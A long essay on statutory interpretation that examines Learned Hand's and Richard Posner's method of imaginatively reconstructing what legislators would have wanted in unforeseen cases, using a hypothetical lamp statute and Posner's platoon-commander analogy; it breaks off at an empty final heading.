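# Imaginative reconstruction and the judge as a faithful agent of the legislature

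## The case a statute's authors did not foresee

Imaginative reconstruction is a method of interpreting statutes in cases that the legislature never considered. The judge decides such a case by asking how the legislators who passed the statute would have wanted it to apply. The American judge Learned Hand used this method in the first half of the twentieth century, and Richard Posner, a later judge and legal scholar, named and defended it. Lawyers argue about it because it requires a judge to act on a decision that nobody made. Anyone who works to another person's instructions, such as a servant or a soldier, faces the same difficulty, and so now do AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

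The enacting legislature is the one that passed the statute, not the current one, and its members may have been dead for a century. An unforeseen case is one that the people who wrote a statute or instruction did not consider when they wrote it.

Even a simple order leaves things unsaid. In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), an early American treatise on interpretation, Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat." Lieber counted eight things that she means but does not say. The servant should go now, or as soon as he has finished his other work. The money is for the meat, not a gift to him. He should buy the sort of meat the household usually uses for soup, the best he can get at a fair price, from the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change, add nothing nasty to the meat on the way home,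 and give it to the family rather than keep it. Lieber argued that if the housekeeper spelled out all eight, each would need explaining in turn, so she would eventually have to rely on the servant's common sense and good faith.

English drafters had tried the other course, adding more and more specifications, until Sir Robert Peel told the House of Commons that he was usually lost before the end of a single clause. William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition of Lieber's book, added an example from a coroner's inquest. In 1838 the boiler of a Thames steamer burst and killed a fireman named Andrew Brown. The jurors' finding was very long and even gave the quantities of boiling water (ten gallons) and hot coals (half a bushel), but the Court of Queen's Bench found it fatally defective. The jurors had given the date Brown was aboard but not the date of the explosion, and they had written that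 he "instantly died," which the judges thought might mean the next day.

But the housekeeper took all eight of Lieber's points for granted and would confirm each one if the servant asked before leaving, so none of them is an unforeseen case in the sense that matters here. A harder case arises if he finds that the price of beef has tripled overnight. She never thought about that, so he can't recover an answer she already had and can only try to work out the one she would have given.

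### How a statute comes to lack an answer

Suppose that in 1895 a state legislature passes a Lake Lamps Act: "Every boat on a public lake after dark shall carry a lighted lamp at the bow." The owner of a boat without a lamp pays ten dollars. Boats have been running into each other at night, and two people have drowned.

Some of the trouble will come from vague words. It may not be clear whether a raft of logs is a boat, or whether twenty minutes after sunset is "after dark." Lieber observed that lawgivers everywhere had struggled to define "arms," partly, he thought, because one kind of object shades into the next. He described a criminal trial in which one honest witness swore to seeing a bloodstained bench in a certain room, and another, just as honest, swore to a bloodstained table and no bench. Both had seen the same object, which was high and wide for a bench but low and narrow for a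 table.

A drafting slip differs from an unforeseen case because the legislators had an answer but failed to write it down. Perhaps a clerk copied "bow" as "stern." Real slips can be hard to correct. Lieber repeats a story from Lord Campbell's lives of the judges about Lord Loughborough, a former Lord Chancellor, who drafted an act to stop rich young men from ruining themselves by granting annuities while under age. Parliament repealed the act because its wording was inaccurate, then passed three more acts to explain the repeal, and Campbell thought the result still needed revising.

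Legislators also leave gaps on purpose. The lake-town members and the city members may have disagreed about how bright the lamp had to be, and agreed to leave the question to the courts. In that case, a judge who asks what brightness the legislators would have chosen wrongly assumes that they never considered the question.

Some cases turn on facts the legislature never considered. Suppose that in 1925 a pilot lands a seaplane on the lake and taxis across to the jetty in the dark, with no lamp. No member of the 1895 legislature had ever seen an aeroplane. Lieber's own example was whether the word "highway" includes railways in laws older than the railways. In a note on the passage, Hammond correctly answers that it depends on the law in question. A North Carolina court held that a railroad was not a highway under a statute that punished robbery in or near a highway with death. Yet American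 lawyers almost universally accepted that railways were improved highways when the issue was whether the state could take private land to build one. The answers differed because the two rules had different purposes.

The seaplane differs from the log raft because the legislators of 1895 knew about log rafts and might have had a view on them, whereas seaplanes had not yet been invented. Many lawyers would still describe the seaplane as another puzzle about the vague word "boat."

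### Actual intent, purpose and counterfactual intent

A judge who wants to follow the legislature in the seaplane case could be looking for any of three things. The word "intent" covers all of them, which causes much confusion.

Actual intent is what the legislators meant the statute to do about the case at hand. If a member had asked during the debate whether canoes needed lamps, and the bill's sponsor had said yes to general agreement, that exchange would be evidence of actual intent about canoes. The legislators had no intent about seaplanes, so even a complete record of the debate would not reveal one.

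Purpose is what the people who wrote a statute or instruction meant it to achieve, as distinct from its words. It applies even to cases that nobody considered. The legislators wanted to prevent collisions, and a seaplane crossing dark water can run down a rowing boat, so purpose weighs in favour of fining the pilot. But a purpose alone sets no limit on how far to pursue it. Preventing collisions would equally justify requiring a second lamp at the stern or banning boating at night, and the legislators voted for neither. They voted to reduce collisions by imposing the burden of one lamp per boat.

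Counterfactual intent is what an author would have intended for a case they never considered, if they had considered it. It depends on what the author would have been willing to give up as well as on the author's aim, so it can differ from purpose. Suppose the seaplane's propeller is at its nose, where a boat has its bow. Legislators who had thought about that might have told pilots to hang the lamp from a wing, left aircraft to a separate act, or declined to burden an airmail service that the lake towns badly wanted. Each of these choices is compatible with a sincere wish to prevent collisions. But the judge can only fine the pilot or let him go, so even if she is confident about what the legislators would have done, she may not know which to choose.

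The two best-known American schools of statutory interpretation, textualism and purposivism, do not start with imaginative reconstruction. Textualists hold that judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words, read in context, and not intentions that the legislature never enacted. They would ask whether a reasonable reader of the Act would count a seaplane on the water as a boat. Purposivists hold that judges should read a statute to carry out its purpose, so they would ask whether a lamp on the seaplane prevents the kind of accident that worried the legislature. Most American adherents of both schools call the judge a faithful agent of the legislature, whose duty is to carry out the legislature's decisions and not her own preferences, but they disagree about what that duty requires.

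The labels make judges seem further apart than they are. Nelson (2005), in *What Is Textualism?*, names Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas and Judge Frank Easterbrook as textualism's champions, and points out that no textualist reads words out of context. Nelson, himself a textualist, compares the school with "intentionalism," whose adherents want courts to enforce the directives that the enacting legislators understood themselves to be adopting. In his account, both kinds of judge try to work out what the enacting legislature meant. They differ mainly in method, since textualists prefer firm rules about evidence and interpretation while intentionalists prefer a more open inquiry. He may well be right, but agreeing to look for what the legislature meant does not settle the seaplane case, because the legislature had no intention about seaplanes.

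### Questioning an absent lawmaker

Aristotle had already asked the counterfactual question in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the chapter on equity. He argued that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right every time, so the lawgiver lays down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. When an exception turns up, the gap should be filled "just as the lawgiver himself would do if he were present," by adding the exception he would have written into the law had he thought of such a case. Aristotle attributed the gap to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawgiver. He compared the correction to the leaden rule that builders used in the Lesbian style of masonry, which bends to the shape of each stone. He was concerned with general words that cover a case they should not, and he had in mind a single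 lawgiver, whose answer is easier to imagine than a legislature's.

English judges developed a similar idea, known as the equity of a statute. *The Equity of a Statute*, an early twentieth-century article, quotes at length from the note on *Eyston v. Studd* by Edmund Plowden, a sixteenth-century law reporter. In that case, a wife and her husband settled land she owned on the two of them and their descendants. After he died, she remarried and transferred the land again for the benefit of herself and her new husband. Her son by the first marriage claimed that she had forfeited it under an act of Henry VII's reign. The words of the act covered what she had done, but the judges refused the forfeiture because Parliament had been aiming at widows who held land that came from their husbands and used it to disinherit the husbands' heirs, whereas this land had been the wife's own from the start.

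Plowden drew a method from the decision. When you read a statute, he advised, suppose that the lawmaker is present and that you have asked him your question, and then "give yourself such an answer as you imagine he would have done." Judges could use this method to narrow a statute's words, as they had for the widow, or to extend the statute to cases its words did not cover. Courts later rejected the doctrine by name but kept reaching similar results. American judges held, for instance, that an act of Congress granting land to a "single man" who settled in a territory included an elderly widow.

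Lord Tenterden, an English chief justice of the early nineteenth century, rejected this approach. He thought it safer to abide by the plain words, even though he accepted that the legislature might have provided for other cases had anyone drawn its attention to them. He thought it dangerous for judges to act on the answer to Plowden's question, but he did not claim that the question had no answer.

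The English jurist William Blackstone saw merit in both positions in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). Since no legislator can foresee every case, he wrote, someone must have the power to define the exceptions the legislator would have expressed had he foreseen them. But if he had to choose, Blackstone preferred law without equity to equity without law, because a judge who used that power too freely would become a legislator, and there would be as many rules as judges.

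Blackstone also discussed the Roman practice of writing to the emperor for a ruling in doubtful cases, which he thought a bad method, endless and open to favouritism. Plowden's imaginary conversation therefore has advantages over a real one. Blackstone's interpreter looks for the legislator's intentions when he made the law, whereas a legislature questioned about the seaplane in 1925 would consist of different people, who would know whose seaplane it was.

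By the early twentieth century, the American legal scholar John Chipman Gray was treating the counterfactual question as the normal business of interpretation. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, the judge Benjamin Cardozo (1921) quotes Gray's remark that the difficulties arise when "the legislature has had no meaning at all," so that judges have to "guess" what it would have intended on a point it had not considered. Cardozo agrees that finding the legislature's intention may be the least of a judge's troubles, and does not mind if people call the filling of gaps legislation.

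Gray did not think, however, that judges should always try to guess someone's wishes. In *A Realist Conception of Law*, he compares two people who work without express orders. A cook boiling eggs should keep her master's tastes in mind, but a great painter hired by a church to cover a wall should not be thinking about what will please the vestry. Gray thought the judge was like the painter. Where the state has given no direct command, a judge asks what other judges have held or what sound morals require, not what the state would like. Gray's two remarks are consistent if a judge works like the cook when there is a statute and like the painter when there is none. The seaplane case is hard to classify this way because the legislature of 1895 did give a command about boats, but the judge has to decide whether it applies to the pilot.

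## What imaginative reconstruction is

When applying a statute, Learned Hand behaved more like Gray's cook than Gray's painter. He became a federal trial judge in New York in 1909 and an appeals judge in 1924, and he wrote more than two thousand opinions. Lancaster (1956), in *Judge Learned Hand and the Limits of Judicial Discretion*, describes him as hard to classify, a judge who held an old-fashioned belief in legal principles but also the modern view that judges help to make the law. Hand had no name for his way of dealing with unforeseen cases, which is clearest in his decisions.

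### Hand's decisions

A man named Yensavage was hurt in an accident while working for the Lehigh Valley Coal Company. According to OpenJurist, an online collection of American court decisions, he sued for damages in a federal court in New York in November 1912. The statute at issue protected people the company employed. The company argued that its miners were independent contractors, who run their own businesses and sell a finished job, because they had helpers and did not draw ordinary wages.

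Hand, then a trial judge, sat with the appeals court in 1914 and wrote its opinion in *Lehigh Valley Coal Co. v. Yensavage*. He thought it absurd to call such a miner an independent contractor in any sense relevant to the case. The miner had no capital, depended on whatever conditions the company set, and carried on the company's only business. Courts had distinguished employees from contractors largely to decide who should pay when a worker injures a stranger, but the statute had a different aim. "Where all the conditions of the relation require protection, protection ought to be given," Hand wrote. He said judges should read such statutes not like "theorems of Euclid" but with "some imagination of the purposes which lie behind them." The company lost the point, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

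The legislators may well have foreseen this case, since paying miners by the job was common in the Pennsylvania coalfields. That would make the miner more like the log raft than the seaplane. The Supreme Court also took Hand's reasoning further than legislators liked. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), it drew on his opinion when it held that men who sold newspapers on the streets of Los Angeles could count as employees under the federal labour relations act of 1935. Congress amended that act in 1947 to exclude independent contractors. The Congress of 1947 had different members and a different majority, so the amendment is poor evidence of what the Congress of 1935 would have wanted.

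*Borella v. Borden Co.* (1944) arose under the Fair Labor Standards Act, a 1938 federal law that entitles many workers to extra pay for overtime. The Act covered people who produced goods for interstate commerce and anyone in a "process or occupation necessary to the production" of those goods. The Borden Company made dairy products at plants around the country and managed the business from a Manhattan office tower where nothing was manufactured. The tower's porters, elevator operators and night watchmen claimed overtime.

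The word "necessary" doesn't specify how remote a contribution to production can be and still count. A porter who mops the corridor outside the accounts department is in some sense necessary to the production of condensed milk, but so is the dentist who treats the dairy farmer. In 1942 the Supreme Court had held that the Act covered similar staff in buildings where the tenants manufactured goods. Hand had to decide whether it also covered staff in a building where people only directed manufacturing done elsewhere.

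Hand answered with the fullest statement of his method in any of his opinions. He wrote that a judge should start from the statute's purpose and then try to project onto the particular occasion "how we think persons, actuated by such a purpose, would have dealt with it," if it had been put to them at the time. He admitted that this was hazardous but thought a literal reading far less reliable. So the court had to ask whether people who wanted to end overlong hours in the making of goods would have protected a porter in a factory building but not one at head office, and it thought they would not have.

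The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1945. Chief Justice Harlan Stone dissented, complaining of a "house-that-Jack-built" chain of causes that could reach almost any worker. His worry had some force, because on the same day a majority of the Court refused to extend the Act to the maintenance staff of an office building let to various tenants. As a result, porters doing identical work in neighbouring towers could have different rights to overtime. In 1949 Congress narrowed the phrase to closely related work that was "directly essential" to production.

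The boldest of these decisions is *Cabell v. Markham* (1945). During the First World War, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the government seize enemy property in the United States. The enemy owners' creditors could claim payment from the seized property, but only if the debt was "owing to and owned by the claimant prior to October 6, 1917," the day the Act became law. The limit made sense for the first war because it excluded anyone who acquired a claim on enemy property after seizures became possible.

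In December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress widened the government's power to seize foreign property but left unchanged an old cutoff date for creditors' claims. The government then took over the American assets of an Italian company, and one of the company's creditors sued for payment of a debt that had arisen long after the cutoff. Read literally, the Act excluded almost everyone who had become a creditor in the twenty-four years before the war, so hardly any creditor could use the remedy it offered.

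Hand refused to apply the date. He accepted that the literal words are "the primary, and ordinarily the most reliable," guide to the meaning of any document. But he thought it a mark of a mature legal system "not to make a fortress out of the dictionary," and to remember that statutes have purposes, which judges must discover with sympathy and imagination. The Supreme Court affirmed this decision too. In 1946 Congress set up a new procedure for paying such creditors and did not tie it to 1917. This is some evidence that Hand had guessed correctly, though Congress had heard about the problem by then.

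A judge can read elastic words such as "employed" and "necessary" broadly without contradicting the legislature, but cannot do the same with a date. In a 1916 article that Lancaster quotes, Hand wrote that beyond "such ambiguity as the words may honestly carry" a judge's only duty is to understand and obey. *Cabell* is hard to reconcile with that statement. The best defence of the decision is that Congress set the date for one war and no legislator had considered whether it should apply to another. But Congress amended the Act in 1941 and could have removed the date then, which weakens this defence.

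### Where Hand told judges to stop

Hand explained his practice to the public in 1933 in a lecture called "How Far Is a Judge Free in Rendering a Decision?", which the Columbia Broadcasting System carried on national radio. He told listeners that judges say they are finding the intent of a statute, when often the people who wrote it had no intent about the case because they had never thought of it. Strictly speaking, nobody can know what they would have said. Yet a judge who only consults a dictionary may reach a result that every sensible person recognises as the opposite of what the legislature wanted. So the judge takes the words and tries to work out what the government would have done with the case.

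Hand then asked why a judge who can see for himself what is just should care what the government would have done. He answered that the framers of American constitutions wanted government by the people, and gave elected assemblies the power to make laws because they thought assemblies would express a common will. Hand doubted that anyone could say exactly what a common will is, but he thought it enough that the framers did not mean what any one individual thought right. They might have let judges discover the people's will by mixing with the people, but Hand said such a judge would have been a ruler "like the Judges of Israel."

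He therefore concluded that the judge "should go no further than he is sure the government would have gone." A judge in doubt "must stop," even when he is certain what the just result would be, because he can't tell whether society's conflicting interests would have agreed on it.

A judge cannot literally stop, because one side has to win. Hand presumably meant that a doubtful judge should not extend the statute beyond its ordinary reach on a guess. On that reading, the judge in the seaplane case would let the pilot go unless she was sure that the legislature of 1895 would have wanted the lamp on his aircraft. She might be sure that the legislature wanted to prevent collisions but unsure that it would have put the burden on airmen.

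Hand's own decisions are hard to reconcile with the same rule. He called the projection in *Borella* hazardous, and a judge who finds a method hazardous is seldom sure of its results. Perhaps he was still sure about the porters, or perhaps he said "sure" only because he was speaking to a radio audience, and in court he accepted the more likely answer. A judge who needs only a likely answer will extend statutes far more often than one who needs certainty.

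Hand returned to the subject in 1942, in a speech for the 250th anniversary of the highest court of Massachusetts. He distinguished customary law, where he gave judges more room, from "enacted" law, meaning commands the government had deliberately shaped in response to pressure from the people affected. Those people had already argued over the issue in the press, at public meetings and before committees. The statute recorded their settlement, so a judge's only rule for reading it was "to understand what the real accord was." A settlement may be narrower than the aims of the people who pushed for it. Hand's formula in *Borella*, two years later, leaves out this possibility, because the persons "actuated by such a purpose" are an imaginary group who all want the same thing.

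### Posner against the canons

The name "imaginative reconstruction" comes from Posner's *Statutory Interpretation* (1983). Posner had taught law at the University of Chicago and had joined the federal appeals court in Chicago less than two years before the article came out. It continued his earlier article on the interest-group theory of legislation, which treats many statutes as benefits that organised groups obtain from legislators. In the 1983 article, he argued that law schools taught legislation badly and that the traditional rules for reading statutes were empty, then made a proposal of his own.

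Lawyers call those rules the canons of construction. They are rules of thumb, some of them centuries old and in Latin, for what a judge should infer from features of a text. The law professor Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that they are useless as guides because almost every canon has an opposite, and he published a long list of the pairs. Posner agreed but thought the criticism did not go deep enough, since a canon could be wrong even if it had no opposite. He thought most canons are wrong because they rest on the assumption that the legislature is omniscient.

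Suppose the Lake Lamps Act had applied to "rowing boats, sailing boats and steamboats" instead of every boat. According to one canon, the mention of some things implies the exclusion of others, so the judge should conclude that the legislature chose to leave seaplanes out. Posner objected that this would make sense only if all omissions were deliberate. Another canon has the judge assume that every word adds something, but a statute produced by hard bargaining may well contain repetitions that nobody had the time or courage to remove. Judges also presume that a new statute does not repeal an older one without saying so, but legislators do not search all existing statutes for conflicts before each vote.

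He had a different complaint about the canon that judges should give a broad reading to remedial statutes, those meant to cure some social ill. The supporters of such a statute are often too few to pass it alone, so they make concessions to win the votes of doubters. A judge who reads the statute broadly undoes those concessions.

One reasonable defence of the canons is that they might work as a code between courts and drafters. If both sides use the code, it doesn't matter whether the canons describe how legislators think. Posner replied that nobody had shown that drafters in Congress knew or followed the code, and that judges should ask for such evidence before building a method on it. His reply is fair, but it doesn't apply to every canon, because some never depended on what legislators know. Courts read criminal statutes narrowly partly so that people can tell in advance what the state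 will punish, and the pilot who lands on the lake in 1925 can appeal to that reason however the legislators of 1895 worked.

Posner's explanation of why statutes are unclear matters more to his proposal than any single canon does. He thought that bad drafting and failure to agree were common, but that the basic problem was that legislators write a statute before cases arise and can only dimly foresee them. If he is right, even a perfect drafter will leave gaps, and judges need a way to fill them that acknowledges they exist.

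### Posner's method, step by step

Posner told the judge to do her best to see the problem as the legislators who passed the statute would have seen it. She should then "imagine how they would have wanted the statute applied" to the case before her.

The judge begins with the usual materials: the statute's words, its structure, and its legislative history, such as committee reports, debates and earlier drafts. In the seaplane case, she would read the 1895 debates to learn why the lamp had to be at the bow. She would also look at how the same legislators treated other dangers. If they had required lamps on bicycles in the same session, that would suggest they were willing to put small burdens on any new machine that moved in the dark.

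Posner added to this evidence the values and attitudes of the period when the legislature passed the statute. He wrote that it would be foolish to credit the legislators of the 1930s or the 1960s with the doubts about big government and regulation that had become widespread by 1983. He did not think it was a judge's job to update a statute to reflect the values of her own day. She therefore has to reason from opinions she may find mistaken or repellent, which is awkward in cases such as the old dispute over whether women who had gained the vote could also sit on juries.

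The judge also looks for signs of how much freedom the legislature wanted her to have. Occasionally a statute includes an instruction to read it broadly or narrowly, but more often she has to infer the answer from the style of the drafting. When Congress banned agreements in "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act of 1890, it borrowed a phrase that judges had developed in their decisions, and Posner took this as a clue that Congress expected judges to go on developing it. If so, the views of the legislators of 1890 about particular business practices may not control the outcome. A statute full of detailed requirements suggests that the legislature wanted judges to have less freedom, especially if it wrote the statute out of annoyance with their earlier decisions. Posner's extreme example was the constitutional rule that a President must be at least thirty-five, which no court should rewrite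 to admit an unusually mature candidate of thirty.

This step is easy to overlook, but the method would be much more dangerous without it. The judge asks what the legislators would have wanted done about seaplanes, and also whether they would have wanted a judge to do it. They required a single lamp at the bow and set a fine of ten dollars, so they seem to have wanted a clear rule that a lake warden could enforce. If they had instead required boats to "take proper care after dark," she would have had good reason to think that they were leaving the details to the courts.

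If the statute was a compromise and the judge can see where the legislators drew the line, she has to follow it. Her duty is to the bargain, not to the aims of the group that wanted the most from it. Suppose the lake-town members proposed lamps for everything afloat, and the city members agreed to vote for the bill only after the sponsors had taken out rafts and fishing platforms. A judge who extended the Act to a moored bathing platform in the name of safety would give the lake towns something they had failed to get through the legislature. The seaplane is a harder case, because nobody bargained over it. The judge would need to know why the city members objected. Their objection would cover the seaplane if they wanted the Act confined to ordinary boats, but not if they disliked burdening craft that hardly move.

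Sometimes a judge cannot work out what the legislators would have wanted, because the evidence is gone or because they disagreed about something so basic that they had no shared answer. Posner said she should then choose the reading that gives the most reasonable result. The legislators' idea of what is reasonable, as far as she knows it, should guide her, since it may differ from her own. He later made the same point, that the judge should act even without a clear answer, by comparing her to a platoon commander with a garbled order.

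The qualification constrains judges less than it appears to. A judge who knew what the legislators thought reasonable could usually finish the reconstruction, so the fallback applies mostly when she knows little about their views. She must then rely almost entirely on her own sense of what is reasonable. Posner acknowledged that judges must sometimes decide this way. But how well the method keeps judges obedient to the legislature depends heavily on how many cases reach this stage, which Posner's article does not estimate.

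### How Posner differs from Hand, and from Hart and Sacks

Posner and Hand would agree about most cases with good evidence, but they differ on what a judge should do when she is in doubt. In his lecture, Hand required her to be sure and to stop if she was not. Posner asked only that she do as well as she can and then, if need be, be reasonable. In a seaplane case with little evidence, a fine might seem slightly more likely than not to match what the legislature would have wanted. Hand, if he kept to his lecture, would let the pilot go. Posner might fine him, unless he took the Act's precise wording as a sign that the legislature wanted judges to add nothing.

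Hand and Posner also picture the legislature differently. In his opinions, Hand usually started from a purpose and imagined legislators devoted to it. Posner's legislators have purposes too, but they also have constituents, prejudices and deals to keep, and the statute may be a compromise that fully satisfied none of them. Hand had said much the same about enacted law in 1942, so the two men differed more in how they wrote about the method than in what they believed about politics.

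*Cabell* is a good test of the contrast because October 6, 1917 is as specific as the age of thirty-five, and Posner's remarks about detailed statutes seem to imply that a judge should leave the date alone. One can defend Hand in Posner's terms, since the minimum age still applies to the kind of case it was written for, whereas the only war the date was written for had ended. The defence is plausible, but it shows that a judge cannot tell from specific wording alone how much freedom she has, because she must first work out what the legislature was being specific about.

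Posner was more worried about his resemblance to Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two Harvard professors whose teaching materials, *The Legal Process* (1958), shaped how a generation of American lawyers thought about statutes. They too told judges to look for purpose. Unless the contrary was unmistakable, judges should assume that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably." Posner objected that this tells judges to overlook interest groups, popular prejudice and everything else that draws legislators away from the public interest. A judge who ignores all that has only her own idea of the public interest to guide her. Posner thought Hart and Sacks had absorbed the New Deal's confidence in legislation, which fewer people shared by 1983.

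Suppose the main force behind the Lake Lamps Act was a manufacturer who owned the state's only bow-lamp factory. Hart and Sacks would have the judge treat the Act as a safety measure unless this history was too plain to ignore. Posner would have her take the history into account, but it is not obvious how she should then rule. She might imagine the legislators as loyal to the manufacturer and extend the Act to pilots, because he would have wanted to sell them lamps too. Or she might decide that he had won a law only about boats, and limit it to them. Posner's rule about visible compromises favours the narrower reading. Still, anyone who imagines the real legislators instead of reasonable ones must accept that an accurate reconstruction can produce an ugly result. Hart and Sacks may have preferred the fiction of reasonable legislators because it keeps courts from serving private interests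 like the manufacturer's.

### The judge who imagines herself

One objection is that judges will imagine legislators who think as they do. A judge who likes regulation will conclude that the legislature of 1895 would have welcomed a rule for seaplanes, while a judge who dislikes it will conclude that the legislature would have opposed one. This can happen even when both judges are honest, because each asks what sensible people would have wanted and starts from her own view of what is sensible.

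Posner answered that the irresponsible judge "will twist any approach to yield the outcomes that he desires," and that a stupid judge will do the same without noticing. An interpretive method is meant for judges who try to follow it, and Posner believed that a reasonably intelligent judge who honestly tries to put herself in the legislators' place will do better than she would with the canons.

He is largely right about the wilful judge. Llewellyn's list shows how easily such a judge could find a canon for either side, and dictionaries offer a choice of definitions. But some methods are harder to abuse than others because misuse is easier to detect. Anyone with a copy of the Lake Lamps Act can catch a judge who misstates what it requires, but if she misstates how dead legislators would have voted on a machine they had never seen, her critics can only offer a rival guess.

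The reply is even weaker for the judge who is neither wicked nor stupid, and the objection is mainly about her. In a 1926 birthday tribute to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, Hand wrote that judges tend to be people of strong will and set beliefs, almost inevitably "drawn from the propertied class," who share its assumptions. People rarely experience an assumption as a preference. To the judge, it feels like something any reasonable legislator would have taken for granted, so she includes it in her reconstruction without examining it. Later studies of how accurately people guess one another's wishes give this worry some support.

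Posner's steps offer a better answer than the one he gave. A judge who has to collect evidence about the attitudes of 1895 will sometimes find that they differed from her own, and a judge who has to follow the line of a compromise can't just pick the side she favours. If her opinion describes the debates, the other statutes of the session and the deal with the city members, a critic can also check that account and show where it is wrong. But these checks are strongest where the record is full. On a thin record, the judge has little to correct her first impression, and Posner still tells her to go on and decide reasonably.

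Hand's limit addresses that weakness, because a judge who may act only when she is sure has to stop where the evidence runs out, before she starts relying on her own views. The safeguard is imperfect, since people can be sure and still be wrong. It also means that some pilots will go free whom the legislature of 1895 would probably have fined. But Hand's reply to the objection was better than Posner's, and he gave it fifty years before Posner had to face it.

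## Posner's analogy between a judge and a platoon commander

In October 1986, three years after he named the method, Posner defended it in a lecture at Case Western Reserve University, published as *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution* (Posner, 1986). He started from a difference between statutes and the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up through their own decisions. He explained that judges may restate a common-law rule whenever they find better words, because the rule is theirs, while a statute is a message from somebody else. When a message is unclear, people ask the sender to repeat it, rather than working out its meaning by logic alone or asking which meaning would do the country most good. A judge can seldom ask the sender, so Posner looked for another job in which people must act on unclear messages from superiors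 they can't reach.

### The garbled order

Posner imagined a platoon commander whose men are leading an attack when they come upon an enemy pillbox, a small fortified gun post that nobody had expected. He can attack it head-on or try to go round it to the left. He radios the company commander, his superior, for instructions. The company commander replies "Go," but the rest of the message is garbled. The platoon commander tries to radio back for clarification but can't get through.

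Posner thought it would be wrong for him to do nothing until the radio worked again. The one word he heard makes it plain that the company commander wanted him to get past the pillbox by one route or the other. And the company commander would surely rather he picked a route himself than let the attack fail. A responsible officer would therefore ask what his superior would have wanted him to do if communications failed. Posner believed that judges should ask the same kind of question about legislators, for these reasons:

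1. Legislators are the judge's superiors, and she has a duty to carry out their orders.
2. Their order is unclear about the case before her.
3. She cannot ask them what they meant.
4. If she does nothing, she defeats the part of the order that did reach her.
5. She should therefore ask what they would have wanted her to do, and do it.

This is close to the definition Posner gave in 1983, but the question now takes the breakdown into account. Suppose the platoon commander thinks it slightly more likely that the order was to attack head-on. If he attacks wrongly, he may lose half his men for nothing, whereas a mistaken detour would delay him by ten minutes. The company commander probably ordered a frontal attack, yet he would probably want an officer who wasn't sure of that to go round. Similarly, a judge may think it slightly more likely than not that the legislators of 1895 would have wanted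 lamps on seaplanes, and still doubt that they would have wanted her to fine a man when she was so unsure.

The example also makes the judge's task look easier than it is. The platoon commander had just told the company commander about the pillbox, and the company commander gave an answer. The platoon commander is therefore trying to recover an actual intention that the radio failed to carry. Nobody told the legislature of 1895 about the seaplane, so the judge can look only for what it would have intended had it known. The example would fit her case better if the radio had failed before the platoon commander could report the pillbox. But then he would not have heard the word "Go," and Posner's argument depends heavily on it.

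Even the word "Go" is less clear than Posner supposed, because it could begin "Go back" or "Go no further." An order to retreat would be an odd reply to an officer who had asked which of two routes to take, but a company commander who has just learned of an unexpected pillbox might reconsider the attack. A judge can misread the clear part of a statute in the same way. The Lake Lamps Act shows that the legislators wanted lamps on boats, but not that they wanted them on everything else that crosses the water.

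### Is a judge in the platoon commander's position?

Posner answered several objections to the analogy before he turned to real cases. An obvious one is that a legislature doesn't command judges as an army commands its officers. It can't remove a judge for a bad guess, and judges can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution. Posner replied that armies and businesses are also less orderly than their formal structures suggest, and that communication breaks down in combat at least as badly as it does between legislators and judges. His reply shows that military superiors have trouble communicating with their subordinates, but it doesn't show that legislators are a judge's superiors.

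Posner openly based his theory on the political view that judges are properly subordinate to legislators, which he didn't claim to have proved. The theory also rests on the belief that people can carry out someone else's unclear plan. He suspected that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted courts to have the power to invalidate obsolete statutes, would reject the first premise and that Easterbrook would reject the second.

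The platoon commander and his superior both want the attack to succeed, but a judge may think a statute foolish or know that a lobby paid for it. Posner answered that judges and legislators don't need to share values, because their common enterprise is the "peaceable and orderly governance of the United States." An officer, too, may disagree with the aims of the war he is fighting. This shared goal gives a judge a good reason to carry out a law she dislikes, but it is much too broad to settle whether a seaplane needs a lamp.

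To settle that, Posner told the judge to advance the enterprise that the legislators started when they passed this statute. That enterprise is hard to identify if a lamp manufacturer was behind the Act. The platoon commander doesn't have this difficulty, because everyone in the company knows what the attack is for.

Critics might also say that an officer who can't make out his order will do what he thinks best, which a judge shouldn't do. Posner replied that the officer isn't so free, because he is subordinate to military doctrine as well as to his superior. A judge shouldn't decide public policy by her own idea of right and wrong, just as a lieutenant doesn't decide how the United States Army attacks. Posner wrote that "creative and willful are not synonyms," and the judge has to be creative in imagining how someone else would have acted.

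A judge, though, has no clear equivalent of military doctrine. The nearest is the canons of construction, most of which Posner had rejected in 1983. Officers also don't treat doctrine as a tight constraint. According to the U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0*, a later manual on command, effective leaders recognise when doctrine no longer fits the situation, and adapt.

The Lake Lamps Act gives its orders to boat owners, so the pilot seems closer to the platoon commander than the judge does. Posner thought legislators address a statute both to the people it regulates and to the judge, and that a trained, disinterested interpreter is competent to read unclear commands as well as clear ones. He was probably right about the judge's competence. But when she guesses, the consequences fall on the pilot, who would have had to make the same guess about the legislators of 1895 before he landed, without her training.

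The weakest premise is that doing nothing defeats the order, and Posner's replies don't address it. If the platoon halts, the attack fails, but a court that finds a statute inapplicable still decides the case under whatever other law there is. Suppose the seaplane hits a rowing boat and the rower sues. A judge who holds that the Act doesn't cover seaplanes will then ask whether the pilot was careless under the common law, and decide for one of them. If instead the state sues for its ten dollars, the judge will decide for the pilot.

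Easterbrook, who would treat a statute as inapplicable unless it expressly addresses the matter or leaves it to the courts to develop, is therefore not asking judges to act like a commander who sits down in front of the pillbox. Posner also objected that legislators foresee so little that much legislation would become obsolete within a few years if courts didn't help. This is a better argument than the analogy, but it depends on whether the law that applies instead of the statute gives worse results than a guess at the legislators' wishes, and that will vary from one statute to the next.

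The judge is also less isolated than the platoon commander. Posner mentioned that courts have sometimes heard testimony from legislators or consulted what they said after a statute passed, though he saw many problems with both practices and endorsed neither. And a legislature that dislikes a decision can amend the statute for the future, whereas a company commander can't save an attack that has already failed.

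### What commanders tell their subordinates in advance

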